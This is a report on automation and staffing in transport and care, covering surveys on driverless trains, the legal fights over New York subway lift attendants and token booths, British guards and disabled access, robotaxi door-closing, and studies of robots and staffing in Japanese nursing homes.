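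The researchers also looked for what distinguished supporters of autonomous trains from opponents, and they reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when some other factor goes up by one unit. Here are the three results that matter most, applied to a person who starts with a 50% chance:

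| One point more on a five-point scale of | Outcome | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing operators' presence | Stronger support for autonomous trains | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| Valuing remote help, screens and other substitutes | Stronger support for autonomous trains | 1.44 | 59% |
| General fear of autonomous trains | Stronger intention to use them | 0.30 | 23% |

The 0.60 means that people who care more about having staff aboard are less keen on autonomous trains. The paper's abstract presents this as a sign that people need an operator present to support automation. These people might change their minds if the trains had staff, but they might also dislike the whole idea. The preference for GoA3 over GoA4 is better evidence that staff would help. The 1.44 is also fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.96, where a ratio of 1 would mean no relationship.

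It also isn't clear that respondents wanted reassurance in the sense of company or a calming presence. Two of the four questions behind the "operator presence" score asked about an attendant who could drive the train if necessary. Respondents rated these 3.95 and 3.89 out of 5 for importance, about the same as having staff to talk to and get help from, at 3.88. A spare driver is there to take control if needed, and people should want one less as they come to trust the system. Interactive displays for information also scored 3.95, while remote operators reached by phone or app scored 3.45 and robots on board scored 2.77.

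The sample was not very representative. Nearly half the respondents lived in southern Europe, and the finding that northerners were keener on autonomous trains but preferred lower grades of automation is based on 40 people. About 44% took a train less than once a month or had not taken one all year. The 138 volunteers were less inclined to use autonomous trains than the 381 members of a paid panel. Men made up 61% of the sample and were less likely than women to prefer a human driver, so a balanced sample would probably have been more cautious. Women and disabled people placed more importance on having staff aboard.

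Earlier studies reviewed by Borsci and colleagues give more detail about what people fear. In French interviews by Lemonnier and colleagues, participants associated a train without staff with feeling abandoned, especially in a medical emergency or when their personal safety was at risk. They also distrusted remote supervisors, who might be busy with several trains or not understand from a distance what was happening. In Dutch focus groups, having staff on board consistently ranked among the best solutions.

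In Australia in 2017, Fraszczyk and Mulley found that more than 60% of their participants wanted a fully autonomous train to keep a driver's cab as a visible backup, even if it served no practical purpose. An empty cab can't help anyone who collapses or is being harassed. If it comforts passengers, it must do so by making the train look familiar, which suggests a fear that may fade as they get used to driverless trains.

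### Does riding one help?

Two studies in the same review suggest that people who have experienced autonomous transport are more open to it. Pakusch and Bossauer reported in 2017 that 88% of people who had already used autonomous transport intended to use autonomous public transport. In a German study by Cogan and colleagues, people with any experience of autonomous vehicles were three times as likely as others to strongly support driverless trains.

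But people who like new technology are likely to try it first, so they may have been supporters before they got on. In Borsci and colleagues' survey, 37% of respondents had used an autonomous vehicle of some kind, enough to compare them with the rest, yet experience did not predict support or intention to use. None of these surveys could show fear fading, because none followed the same people from before their first ride until some months after it.

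People are more willing to ride unattended trains than they say. Driverless lines in Copenhagen, Tokyo and dozens of other cities carry passengers every day. If only 7% of people were prepared to board an unattended train, the newer lines would have failed commercially, and cities would hardly have kept building more.

People who ride trains without staff aboard aren't necessarily comfortable doing so. A commuter may dislike it and still take the train because driving would take an hour longer. Anyone too frightened to travel is missing from the ridership figures and from any survey handed out on the platform. Others may ride every morning but take a taxi home at night, and the operator wouldn't see this in the daily total unless it looked at the late trains separately. Metros are also an easy case, because the next station is usually a couple of minutes away. On a rural line, a worried passenger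 might have to wait half an hour to get off.

A fair test would put attendants on some late trains but not others, keep the timetable the same, and count who travels. New York's subway lifts have for years offered much of what such a test needs.

### The lift attendants of upper Manhattan

Five subway stations in upper Manhattan lie so far underground that most passengers take a lift to the street. The deepest, at 191st Street, is 180 feet down. The lifts are automatic, but one lift in each station has an attendant.

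The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, and its predecessors have tried to remove these attendants for about half a century. In the 1970s a state law stopped them at one station, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. The encyclopedia article *Lift operator* says that the MTA planned to remove all the attendants in 2004 but left one per station after riders protested. The MTA tried again in 2007 and gave up when residents and politicians objected.

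In 2018 the MTA proposed moving the remaining attendants to other work. It expected this to save $11 million over five years, NY1 reported. The Transport Workers Union gave leaflets to riders and negotiated with the head of the subway. On 30 October, TWU Local 100's *Elevator Positions are Saved* (2018) announced that the MTA had dropped the plan.

The saving comes to $2.2 million a year. Staffing five posts around the clock takes 43,800 hours a year, so each attendant hour costs about $50. At a busy time hundreds of people might share that cost. But a reporter who spent a night at 191st Street for Gothamist's *I Spent An Overnight Shift With One Of The Few Remaining Subway* (2019) saw the lift go up and down empty for fifteen or twenty minutes at a time after 1 a.m. Passengers are probably most glad of an attendant at that time of night, but if only four of them used the lift in an hour,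 she would cost $12.50 for each one.

The attendant that night, Lisa Clark, played jazz on her phone and made about 750 trips. Attendants carry no weapons, not even mace, and don't step in if a fight breaks out. Clark mostly avoided talking to strangers for her own safety, and one man had threatened her.

Riders still told Gothamist that attendants made them feel secure. Elizabeth Lorris Ritter, who had campaigned to keep the posts, said that people behave better when somebody is watching, even if that person won't intervene. Attendants also helped in ways that a camera can't. One calmed a claustrophobic woman when their lift got stuck between the street and the platforms, until firefighters got them both out through a hatch. Another called an ambulance for an older man who had collapsed.

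The union also defended the posts because all the attendants are station cleaners on restricted duty for medical reasons. Clark has arthritis, for example, and others are recovering from injuries. Damon Shelley, a union officer, said that no other job in the system avoided physical strain. He said openly that the attendants were good for the public and also "good for people working through physical ailments", so these posts are partly warm-body roles.

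The riders' fear may still be real. The union would have opposed the cuts whatever riders thought, so neither its opposition nor its statement that they "overwhelmingly" felt safer with staff around is evidence of their views. The residents' own campaigns are better evidence, since the residents had no jobs to protect. But protesters are the people who care most, and they pay almost none of the $2.2 million themselves.

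TWU Local 100's *Union Fights MTA Staffing & Safety Cuts at 5 Northern Manhattan Stations* notes that each station has several lifts, at least one of which always has an attendant. A ride at 191st Street takes 35 seconds. An observer by the doors could have gathered better evidence for free by counting how many riders let an empty lift go to wait for the attended one, by day and again at midnight.

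### From the lifts to the courts

By December 2021 the MTA had replaced the lifts at all five stations (MTA, 2021). Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations* reports that the MTA made another attempt in 2023, arguing that the new lifts had better security and communications systems, so the attendants could go back to cleaning. The union replied that many of them had disabilities that made cleaning difficult. Reports of the number affected range from 19, in The Chief, to the union's figure of 27.

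The union and several local politicians sued, and in August 2023 Justice J. Machelle Sweeting ordered the MTA to keep the attendants where they were. Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order* quotes her ruling that removing them amounted to closing "the means of access to a subway station". The lifts work without an attendant, and unattended ones were already running beside them, so her reasoning makes sense only if some riders can't or won't use a lift alone.

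According to TWU Local 100, the MTA could still cut the posts under the order if it held public hearings first, and the judge did not decide whether the cuts would also violate the city's human rights law by making the subway harder for disabled people to use.

In September 2026 another Manhattan judge ruled on a similar question about subway station agents, who used to sell fares from booths. *MTA loses bid to eliminate mandatory staffing of subway token booths* (Nessen, 2026) reports that most riders now pay at the turnstile with a phone or bank card, but the subway still has about 2,400 agents. The MTA had wanted to leave a booth locked for an eight-hour shift when its agent was ill or on holiday. Justice Nicholas Moyne blocked the plan, partly because the MTA had again failed to hold a hearing. He also found that the plan would unlawfully deny riders with mobility and visual impairments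 equal access. Sharon McLennon-Wier, a plaintiff who is blind and runs a disability rights group, said that riders need agents for directions, for help with the payment machines and for safety, above all in an emergency.

The argument that persuaded the public was mostly about crime, but the courts accepted arguments about access and procedure. Giving directions to a blind passenger is part of the care role, and the passenger would need them just as much in a city without crime.

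### Fears that familiarity doesn't cure

Riders in the 1950s needed a recorded voice to talk them through using an automatic lift. Two generations later, hardly anyone in the New York dispute seems to have worried about pressing the buttons. Riders wanted an attendant because they feared drug users, illness and being stuck in a breakdown.

Passengers' fear of other people has little to do with how well they know the lift. Ritter told Gothamist that discomfort had risen over the previous couple of years along with open drug use, though riders were taking the same lifts as before. The fear also depends on who can get in. An office building can put a doorman in the lobby to turn strangers away, but a subway station has to admit everybody. This may be why office operators disappeared despite the Chicago union's warnings, while subway attendants have remained. Even if riders feel safer with attendants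 there, that doesn't show that attendants prevent assaults.

The fear of being stranded may even grow with experience, because regular users learn how often the equipment fails. In a dispute that the MTA settled in July 2026, disability advocates said that the subway had at least 25 lift failures a day, with a median length of about four hours. Khalifeh (2026), in *MTA settles suit to make subway elevators more reliable*, reports that lifts now work 95% to 98% of the time and that the MTA has promised to stay above 95%. A wheelchair user needs a working lift at both ends of the journey. If each works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the user will find a lift out of service on almost one journey in ten. At 98%, this falls to about one in 25.

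Better lifts would reduce this fear, as would reliable warnings, which the settlement requires. When a lift is broken, an attendant can tell a stranded passenger which station to use instead and stay until help arrives. A voice link might do part of this if somebody who knows the station answers quickly, but the French interviewees doubted that this would happen.

A few months of extra staff on a new driverless line may be enough for passengers who are nervous about the technology, but won't do much for a woman alone in a carriage at midnight a year later, after they have gone.

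## What help do passengers lose when the driver goes?

Drivers and guards do many things for passengers besides running the train, and their rulebooks don't mention all of them. The German Aerospace Center's *Autonomous rail transport* (2026) describes a German project that tried to make a complete list. Researchers took the explicit tasks from official regulations and the implicit ones from first-hand accounts, and identified more than 100. If an operator automated only the tasks in the rulebook, passengers could lose help that staff had been giving for years.

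More than 1,500 people took part in the project's passenger survey. Over half wouldn't mind self-driving suburban trains in their area, and more than one in five would prefer them. Support was slightly lower for regional and long-distance trains. Many worried about who would help them on the spot if the equipment failed or something unusual happened. *Perceived risks and benefits of automation in heavy rail*, by Schnücker, Quante and Voß, reports on a survey of 942 people from the same project. Passengers with reduced mobility wanted staff aboard the most, and people who had already used automated transport wanted them the least. Experience may well calm a nervous passenger, but it doesn't remove a wheelchair user's need for a ramp.

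Staff feared that their jobs would become less varied and give them less freedom to make decisions. In Schnücker and colleagues' workshops with six drivers and two attendants, some drivers feared losing their jobs, while others liked the idea of regular hours in one place. Eight people are too few to generalise from, but the fear of dull work is reasonable if the remaining job is mostly watching a machine. The German DLR is sceptical of GoA2, in which the driver stays in the cab mainly to supervise, because the work is monotonous. An attendant who spends the shift helping passengers would have a very different job.

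How much passengers lose depends on which tasks can pass to equipment or to remote presence. Here is a rough division for six of them:

| Task | Equipment | Remote presence | Someone on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding in a wheelchair | Level platforms, automatic ramps, perhaps automatic securement | Can alert staff at the next station | Places a portable ramp, pushes the chair, fastens the straps |
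| Guiding a blind passenger | Spoken announcements | Can give directions by phone | Offers an arm, finds a seat |
| Sudden illness | Alarm button | Can call an ambulance and hold the train at a station | Gives first aid, stays with the patient |
| Evacuation | Emergency lighting, recorded instructions | Can give instructions that fit the situation | Leads people out, helps those who can't walk |
| Harassment | Cameras | Can speak to the carriage and send police | Steps in, moves the victim elsewhere |
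| Information during disruption | Screens, apps | Can answer questions and book a taxi | Helps people who can't use a screen or phone |

### Ramps and straps

Fewer than 2% of Britain's stations have platforms level with the train, according to DPTAC (2022), the committee that advises the UK government on transport for disabled people. At the others, a wheelchair user needs somebody to put down a ramp. Only 11% of stations have staff at all times, and another 45% have them for part of the day. The figures come from a 2015 industry report, so DPTAC treats them as indicative.

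Building work would reduce the need for staff to put out ramps, but better driving software won't. Giving one station step-free routes to its platforms, at the standard for new stations, costs about £3 million. Doing this across the whole network would take around 100 years at current rates of spending, and closing the gap between the platform and the train would cost extra. A new metro can be built with platforms level with its trains, so its attendants may have little ramp work to do.

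A ramp and a member of staff nearby aren't always enough to get a passenger onto a train. In 2023 ScotRail introduced a new way of helping passengers board trains on which the driver controls the doors, but it had trained station staff to use only the ramps kept on platforms, not those carried on trains. In *Accessible travel*, the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says it feared that a passenger might be unable to board if the train's own staff weren't available. ScotRail planned to have platform ramps at all the affected staffed stations by July 2024.

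On American buses, someone may also have to fasten the wheelchair in place. Federal rules, reproduced on FindLaw, require operators' staff to help with "securement systems, ramps and lifts" when necessary or on request, even if they have to leave their seats. The transport department's explanation, on Corada's *Section 37.165 Lift and Securement Use*, adds that a driver may have to push a manual wheelchair up a steep ramp. This duty overrides any union agreement that drivers stay in their seats.

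The rule places the duty on the operator's personnel, so it is unclear what happens on a bus with no staff aboard. The Federal Transit Administration asks in its *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) whether such a bus counts as accessible under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but doesn't answer yes or no. Developers have built devices that secure a wheelchair automatically, but the agency says more research is needed to determine whether some of them meet the legal standards.

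Temporary pilots open to the public have no blanket exemption from accessibility requirements. Every vehicle that a public body acquires for a fixed route must be accessible. A public on-demand service may include inaccessible vehicles if disabled riders get an equivalent service, judged by factors such as waiting time, fares and hours. The Federal Transit Administration (2022) found that accessibility in early automated-bus pilots relied heavily on the attendant aboard. Those pilots therefore provide little evidence of how disabled riders would manage alone.

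### Getting on, and getting off again

In 2017 Britain's rail regulator sent 59 disabled people on 318 train journeys without booking any help in advance. When they asked for help, they got it 93% of the time for boarding but only 78% of the time for getting off, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *A Mystery Shop of Turn-up-and-go Services* (2017). Passengers on the platform can look for somebody to ask, but those already on the train often depend on staff at one station having told staff at the next, and poor communication between staff was a common complaint. Staff also put one visually impaired traveller on the wrong train, and he had to get off at the next station by himself.

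Some help requires attention but no physical strength. The Office of Rail and Road's *Experiences of Passenger Assist 2025-2026* (2026), a survey of people who had booked help, includes an autistic man who needed somebody to make sure he got off at the right station. The staff met the wrong train. His father, who was waiting for him, saw other passengers getting off and phoned to tell him to get off too. A remote assistant could have made that call if they had known where the train was and that he was still on it.

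A woman over 75 in the same survey needed someone to come to her carriage. The assistant went to help a blind man first and then couldn't get through the crowd, so other passengers helped the woman off. Even on a staffed train, someone has to decide who gets help first when two people need it at once.

### Illness and evacuation

Control-room staff can call an ambulance and hold the train at a station where paramedics can reach it. An attendant would probably have to go through the control room to arrange this anyway. The attendant's advantage is being on board to help in the minutes before the ambulance arrives, which matters most where stations are far apart.

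Evacuation is harder to manage from a distance. In 1985 Paul Cox was the guard on a train that collided with another, and 170 people went to hospital, including his driver, who could do nothing to help. The other train's guard couldn't be moved, so Cox and that train's driver looked after everybody, he told Railway Technology. He believes that having two trained staff on each train saved lives.

The accident is an argument for having more than one trained person, not for a driver or a guard in particular. If both trains had carried only a driver, one able member of staff would have remained, and the same is true if both had carried only a guard. Cox thinks it would be safer to travel with a guard and no driver than with a driver and no guard.

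Gerhard Greiter, a manager at Siemens Mobility, which sells train automation, agrees that automation doesn't replace guards in an evacuation or when disabled people need help boarding. Naumann and Dreßler (2025) describe how control-room staff can drive a train remotely when its automatic system fails. Remote driving may prevent some evacuations, but it won't help passengers in a carriage full of smoke.

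### Does a guard deter assaults?

The campaigner Beth Granter told Lo, in *Driver-only trains*, that she saw a drunk man sexually harassing a woman on a train to Brighton and fetched the guard, and the man stopped. On another train, with no guard, she saw a man secretly photographing a young woman's legs and could do nothing until she reached Brighton. The police there said it was too late because there was no camera footage. Cameras might have helped the police in the second case, but only after the journey.

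However, statistics from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which the rail industry owns, show more injuries and deaths from assaults on trains with conductors than on trains where the driver controls the doors. The RSSB accepts that conductors are unlikely to be causing the assaults. It suggests that the figures differ because the two kinds of train run in different regions, and because passengers may report more when there is somebody to report to.

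Lo says the RSSB concluded from this that guards have little effect on assaults. But regional differences and reporting habits could hide a benefit from guards, just as they could make guards look harmful. The figures also leave out much harassment that doesn't count as assault. A better study would put guards on randomly chosen trains on the same line, then ask passengers what had happened to them instead of relying on reported incidents.

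Guards would also have to be visible to deter anyone. In the regulator's 2017 exercise, travellers on trains that should have had a second member of staff noticed one on only 57% of journeys. On 16% they thought there wasn't one, and on 27% they didn't know. A guard who stays in the rear cab can still help in an evacuation, but probably won't discourage a harasser three carriages away.

### Help Points at empty stations

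Many British stations have a Help Point with a call button, which makes them a good test of remote staffing. In the 2017 exercise, travellers pressed the button on 21 journeys. Somebody answered 16 times and offered help 10 times, but help arrived only 6 times.

A later exercise had better results. In 2021 disabled people tried to travel from 79 stations that were unstaffed or had staff for only part of the day, and Research Institute for Disabled Consumers' *Accessible Travel Policy Implementation Review of unbooked assistance and Help Points* (2022) recorded what happened:

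| What happened | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Found a Help Point | 65 |
| Tried to call | 53 |
| Reached an operator | 46 |
| Travelled after the operator's advice or help | 41 |
| Travelled with help from somebody else | 33 |
| Could not travel | 5 |

The improvement since 2017 may be smaller than it looks, because the later figure includes people who only needed advice. The 33 who travelled with somebody else's help depended on station staff, a guard who happened to notice them, their own carer or a member of the public. They got where they were going, but a disabled person can't plan a journey on the chance that someone on the platform will help.

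Better equipment could fix some of the problems. Only 60% of operators knew which station the caller was at, and only 31% could see the caller on camera. But an operator who can see a wheelchair user still has to find someone nearby to put down a ramp.

### When the timetable breaks down

Booked help is less reliable when trains don't run to plan. In the second half of 2025-26, staff met 83% of passengers within a reasonable time, falling to 73% when the train was delayed and 67% when it was cancelled (Office of Rail and Road). Overall, 77% of passengers received everything they had booked, 12% received some of it and 10% got nothing. These proportions have hardly changed in recent years, but demand has grown. Passengers requested over 1.6 million assists (one assist is all the help a passenger gets at one station) in the year to March 2025, up 18% (Office of Rail and Road).

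Among passengers who knew how to make themselves known to staff, staff met 90% in reasonable time, compared with 50% of those who said they hadn't had enough information. Hindsight may explain some of this gap, since passengers whom nobody met are more likely to decide that their instructions were inadequate. But sending clearer instructions costs little, and equipment does it well.

### Why the guard's other job mattered

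Guards on British trains traditionally close the doors. From 2016 the train company Southern gave this task to drivers, and a long series of strikes followed. The company said it would keep a second person on its trains but free them to help customers directly, because technology had made the guard's door work "obsolete" (Southern). In this report's terms, Southern proposed to turn guards into accompanying staff.

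The safety evidence on doors favours the company. Between 2010 and 2015, trains with conductor-operated doors had 1.35 "fatalities and weighted injuries" at the platform edge per billion passenger journeys, compared with 0.87 for trains with driver-controlled doors. The measure counts an injury as a fraction of a death. These figures give no sign that drivers are worse than conductors at closing doors, though they don't prove that drivers are better, because lines differ in their stations and passengers.

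The risk is tiny in either case. University of Huddersfield's *Driver-only trains safe as trains with driver and guard* summarises an article in which George Bearfield, then the RSSB's director of system safety, put a regular commuter's annual risk of death from train dispatch at about one in 6.7 million, or around 6% of the commuter's total risk on the railway. When MPs on the Transport Committee challenged the idea that driver-only operation is safe "full stop", he replied that the law requires a risk assessment for each location.

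Bearfield also complained that people had confused the safety of the doors with the "distinct" issue of access for disabled people. The two issues are separate, but the guard's job connected them. If only the guard can close the doors, the train can't leave without a guard, so a wheelchair user can count on someone being there to put down the ramp. Once the driver can close them, the train can leave without a guard.

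In November 2017 the drivers' union, Aslef, accepted a deal with Southern that included a 28.5% pay rise over five years and a commitment to have a second safety-trained person on every train it covered, except in exceptional circumstances. By the third anniversary of the campaign against driver-only trains, about 15,000 Southern services had reportedly run without that person. The regulator's published principles allow a train with driver-controlled doors to run with the driver alone if the second person isn't available, provided that the route has passed an assessment for driver-only operation (Office of Rail and Road).

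Disabled passengers are worst off when a train with no helper on board stops at a station with no staff. DPTAC estimates that this may happen at up to 10% of stations, some or all of the time. Passengers there have to book ahead or may have to take a replacement taxi. In a warning to the government quoted by Disability Sheffield, DPTAC said the "toxic combination" of driver-only trains and unstaffed stations fails to meet the needs of many disabled passengers.

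The government had commissioned a report from the consultants Steer on how to reduce the harm. DPTAC urged ministers to treat it with "extreme caution" and called its proposals "wholly inadequate", according to the Association of British Commuters' *Government forced to release Steer report on disabled access* (2019). The association, which campaigns for more staff, argues that nothing else can replace them. That is close to the truth for many wheelchair users today, because fewer than 2% of stations have platforms level with the train. But it goes too far, since wheelchair users don't need a ramp where the platform is level.

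### The ticket offices

The same thing nearly happened at stations. Machines and phones can sell most tickets, and in 2023 there were plans to close nearly 1,000 ticket offices in England. The government argued that staff would be more useful in "multiskilled customer-facing roles", where they could give disabled passengers more help when and where they needed it (ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament).

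This is a reasonable argument if the staff stay and passengers can find them. In the 2017 exercise, 93% of the disabled travellers had no trouble finding the ticket office, while 81% could easily find a member of staff. A ticket office is always in the same place, which particularly helps somebody who can't see a uniform across a concourse. Critics also doubted that the staff would stay. Matthew Smith, a member of DPTAC, resigned as an adviser over the government's staffing policies and warned that closing the offices would make them "drastically worse" (Disability News Service).

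The companies had to consult the public before closing the offices. In *Saving ScotRail*, the union leader Eslamdoust (2025) says that thousands of people responded, passengers overwhelmingly rejected the plan, and the government backed down. She wants credit for her union, which helped to mobilise them, and people who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample. Still, the duty to consult gave opponents a chance to stop the plan, much as the duty to hold a hearing did in New York.

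In autumn 2024 the Scottish Government announced shorter hours at 101 stations, with cuts of up to 98 hours a week. Eslamdoust objects that the government relied on a 2022 consultation instead of holding a new one. PoliticsHome's *Union Urges PM Not To Cut Railway Jobs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a union leader asked the prime minister to ensure that nationalising the railways would not lead to job cuts. Such a promise would protect workers, but a disabled passenger still wouldn't know whether anybody would be on the platform.

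### Who shuts the robotaxi's door?

Waymo's robotaxis can't close their own doors, so if a passenger leaves one open, the car doesn't move until someone shuts it. During a San Francisco power cut that disabled traffic lights, some cars stopped at junctions to request remote assistance, and impatient passengers walked off without closing the doors properly (InsideEVs).

A taxi driver can shut a door that has been left open, but a Waymo has no driver, so the company pays people nearby to do it. In Los Angeles it uses Honk, an app for towing companies, and tow-truck drivers have reported earning up to $24 for closing a door (Fortune, 2026). Freeing a stranded car pays $60 to $80 (Carscoops). In Atlanta, Waymo has been testing a similar arrangement with DoorDash delivery drivers. The companies expect future cars to close their own doors but haven't said when (Euronews, 2026).

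All this help is for the car, so the work fails the perfect-machine test and will disappear when the doors improve. But calling on somebody nearby might work for passengers too. An attendant in every robotaxi would cost about $25 a trip. If one trip in 50 needed a $24 visit from somebody nearby, the average cost would be 48 cents a trip. The passenger would have to wait, and because helping a frail person out of a car takes more skill than shutting a door, the real figure would be higher, though probably still far below $25.

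For some disabled people, having no driver is an advantage. The Department for Transport, replying to a critical report by MPs, listed "carriage refusals" among the failures that affect disabled people's lives. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse a guide dog or lose patience with a slow passenger, but it also has nobody to fold a wheelchair into the boot or walk an unsteady passenger to the front door.

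Whether a rider gains or loses therefore depends on what they need. A blind person who can find the car may gain independence, while someone who can't get into it alone gains nothing. The Federal Transit Administration has published research on automated vehicles in RideChoice, a subsidised scheme in Phoenix for people over 65 and people whose disabilities qualify them for special transport. RideChoice is a "curb-to-curb" service, so even with a human driver it doesn't promise help beyond the pavement. Drivers who give such help do so as a favour, and a company comparing the cost of human-driven and automated rides could easily overlook it.

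### Rules about who must be there

A law or union agreement can require a person to control the vehicle or to help passengers, and the purpose affects where that person needs to be. The American rule on two-person train crews was about control, and so are American licensing rules for commercial drivers. The Federal Transit Administration says the licensing rules don't currently distinguish between a driver, a monitor and a remote operator. A licensed operator in a distant control room might be a good substitute for a driver at the controls, but can't fasten a passenger's wheelchair.

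Aslef's agreement with Southern comes closer to providing help, because it requires the second person to be able to evacuate passengers. Cox objects that Southern's new on-board supervisors can only assist the driver in an evacuation and aren't trained to run one alone. If he is right, they would be of limited use in an accident like his, in which the driver could not help.

Other rules protect workers. American transit agencies that receive federal grants must preserve employees' bargaining rights and arrange for retraining and priority in rehiring. An agency could probably meet these requirements and still run its buses without attendants.

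DPTAC has proposed a minimum standard that covers only assistance. A disabled passenger should always have a member of staff available to help, either at the stations where they get on and off or aboard the train. Staff aboard the train must be able to help with boarding if they are the ones providing this assistance. The standard would let an operator run a train with no staff aboard, as long as it staffed the platforms. DPTAC also suggests technology that would let a passenger at an unstaffed station tell staff on an approaching train that they need help, so that someone is ready with the ramp when the doors open.

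## What happens to care workers when nursing homes bring in robots?

Nursing-home carers help the same residents every day, often for the rest of the residents' lives, while a station assistant may spend only five minutes with a wheelchair user. A machine that takes over some of the carers' lifting or watching could therefore free a lot of time. The home could let its carers spend that time with residents, or employ fewer carers.

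Japan has the best evidence on which of these happens, because its government has subsidised robots in nursing homes since 2015. It did so largely because too few people want care jobs. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that care has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese economy generally. Official estimates put the shortage at 570,000 care workers by 2040. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The state also fixes what nursing homes may charge, so a home can't raise its prices to cover rising wages (the cost disease).

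### Lifting, moving and watching

Japan's trade ministry counts a machine as a robot if it senses something, makes a decision and then acts physically. Many of the machines that nursing homes report under this heading look nothing like a person, and the most common kind may be just a pad in a bed. In 2017, 26% of the homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had at least one robot, up from 17.6% of homes a year earlier:

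| Machine | What it does | Part of the carer's shift it changes | Homes with one, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | Detect that a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help | Night rounds and other checks | 14.9% |
| Transfer aids | Help a carer move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair | Getting residents up and putting them to bed | 7.7% |
| Mobility aids | Help residents walk, use the toilet or bathe | Trips to the toilet and bathroom | 5.3% |
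| Communication robots | Offer comfort and interaction | Keeping residents company | 2.8% |

With sensors, a carer on the night shift can go to the room where somebody has got up instead of opening every door. In a government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms, and 42% said the robots eased the psychological burden. Transfer aids protect carers' bodies, which matters because 14.3% of people who left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason.

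It is less clear whether the machines save time. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) describes a government pilot in 40 nursing homes. Managers said that monitoring robots let one member of staff give help that had previously needed several, but the time required did not fall. Carers found that non-wearable transfer machines took time to use, but thought they improved communication and safety.

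### Using subsidies to isolate cause

Nursing homes with robots employed an average of 87 people in 2017, compared with 78 in homes without them. The homes with robots also had more residents and were more likely to employ a human resources manager. They might have had more staff even without the robots, so the difference doesn't show that robots create jobs.

Eggleston and colleagues got round this problem by using differences between Japan's 47 prefectures, the regions that hand out the subsidies. A subsidy typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home, while others planned none. So two similar homes could have had different chances of getting a robot because they were in different prefectures. The researchers used the planned number of subsidised robots as an *instrumental variable*,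 something that affects which homes get robots but has no other effect on staffing.

For a rough version of the calculation, suppose one prefecture plans to subsidise one robot for every two nursing homes and another plans none. The researchers estimate that about 21 more homes in every hundred would have robots in the first prefecture, and that its homes would have about 6% more care workers on average, after adjusting for other differences. If robots caused the whole gap, those 21 homes must account for all of it, so each must have gained about 28% more care workers (6% divided by 0.21).

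The main result is the estimated 28% increase in care workers, or about twelve more in an average home with 42. The estimated increases were 39% for nurses and 26% for total staff. All the growth was among "non-regular" employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of regular employees did not change significantly.

Robots also seemed to make it easier to keep staff. About a third of managers said retention was a problem, and having robots reduced the chance that a manager said this by 26 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 50 points. In their updated working paper, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) found no significant change in the rate at which care workers left.

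According to the 2021 paper, robots cut the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22%, or some 76,000 yen from an average of 346,000. The researchers suggest that sensors reduced the need for night shifts, or that more nurses went part-time. They had no data on hours, so they couldn't tell whether nurses were earning less for the same work. Care workers' pay did not fall significantly, perhaps because it was already close to the minimum wage. The main results of the 2026 working paper don't cover pay, but a table in the appendix shows a similar fall for nurses.

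### How far to trust the 28%

Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* says the method could "confidently isolate" the effect of the technology. That claim is too strong, because the method works only if the subsidy plans affected staffing only through robots. Municipalities drew up their plans after asking nursing homes whether they intended to buy robots. An area with many ambitious homes might therefore have planned more subsidies, and those homes might also have hired more people.

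The researchers reply that robot subsidies were a small item in a large budget, and that prefectures with and without them had similar labour markets. They checked about twenty characteristics and found no significant differences. But with only 47 prefectures to compare, this test could easily miss a real difference.

The result also depends heavily on what the researchers adjust for. When they controlled for the region and the type of home, but not for how many residents it had or how frail they were, the estimated effect on the number of care workers was slightly negative. It became a 28% increase once they controlled for those too. Adding these controls makes sense because frailer people need more care, but a result that changes sign deserves some caution. A simpler comparison, which made all the same adjustments but did not use the subsidies, found only about 4% more care workers in homes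 with robots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eggleston and colleagues think this estimate is too low because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That is plausible, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between 4% and 28%.

### Following homes over time

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), a second study by three of the same researchers, gives a much smaller figure. It used data from 265 homes that answered surveys in both 2020 and 2022, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. In the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, a 10% increase in robots was associated with a 0.24% increase in staff, or about a fifth of one person in a home with 80 employees. Doubling the number of monitoring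 robots from the average of 7.7 was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses.

The first study estimated the effect of having any robots, and the second the effect of having more of them, so the figures needn't match. But estimates of 12 and 1.2 extra carers are far enough apart that the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

The second study also found that homes with more robots used fewer physical restraints and that their residents had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated with Productivity* (2024), a summary from a technology think tank, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time falls. But mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more by themselves.

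These are all associations. A new manager might buy sensors and also train the staff to turn bedridden residents more often, and then the ulcers would have declined even without the sensors. The surveys were also conducted before and after the worst of the Covid pandemic, which disrupted staffing everywhere. The researchers controlled for Covid and for differences between homes, but they still describe the earlier results as correlational in their 2026 paper.

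### Why would a labour-saving machine go with more staff?

Homes with robots don't dismiss people, since carers are scarce and a manager with unfilled posts has little reason to. But the shortage doesn't explain why these homes would have more staff than others, because prefectures with and without subsidies had similar shortages.

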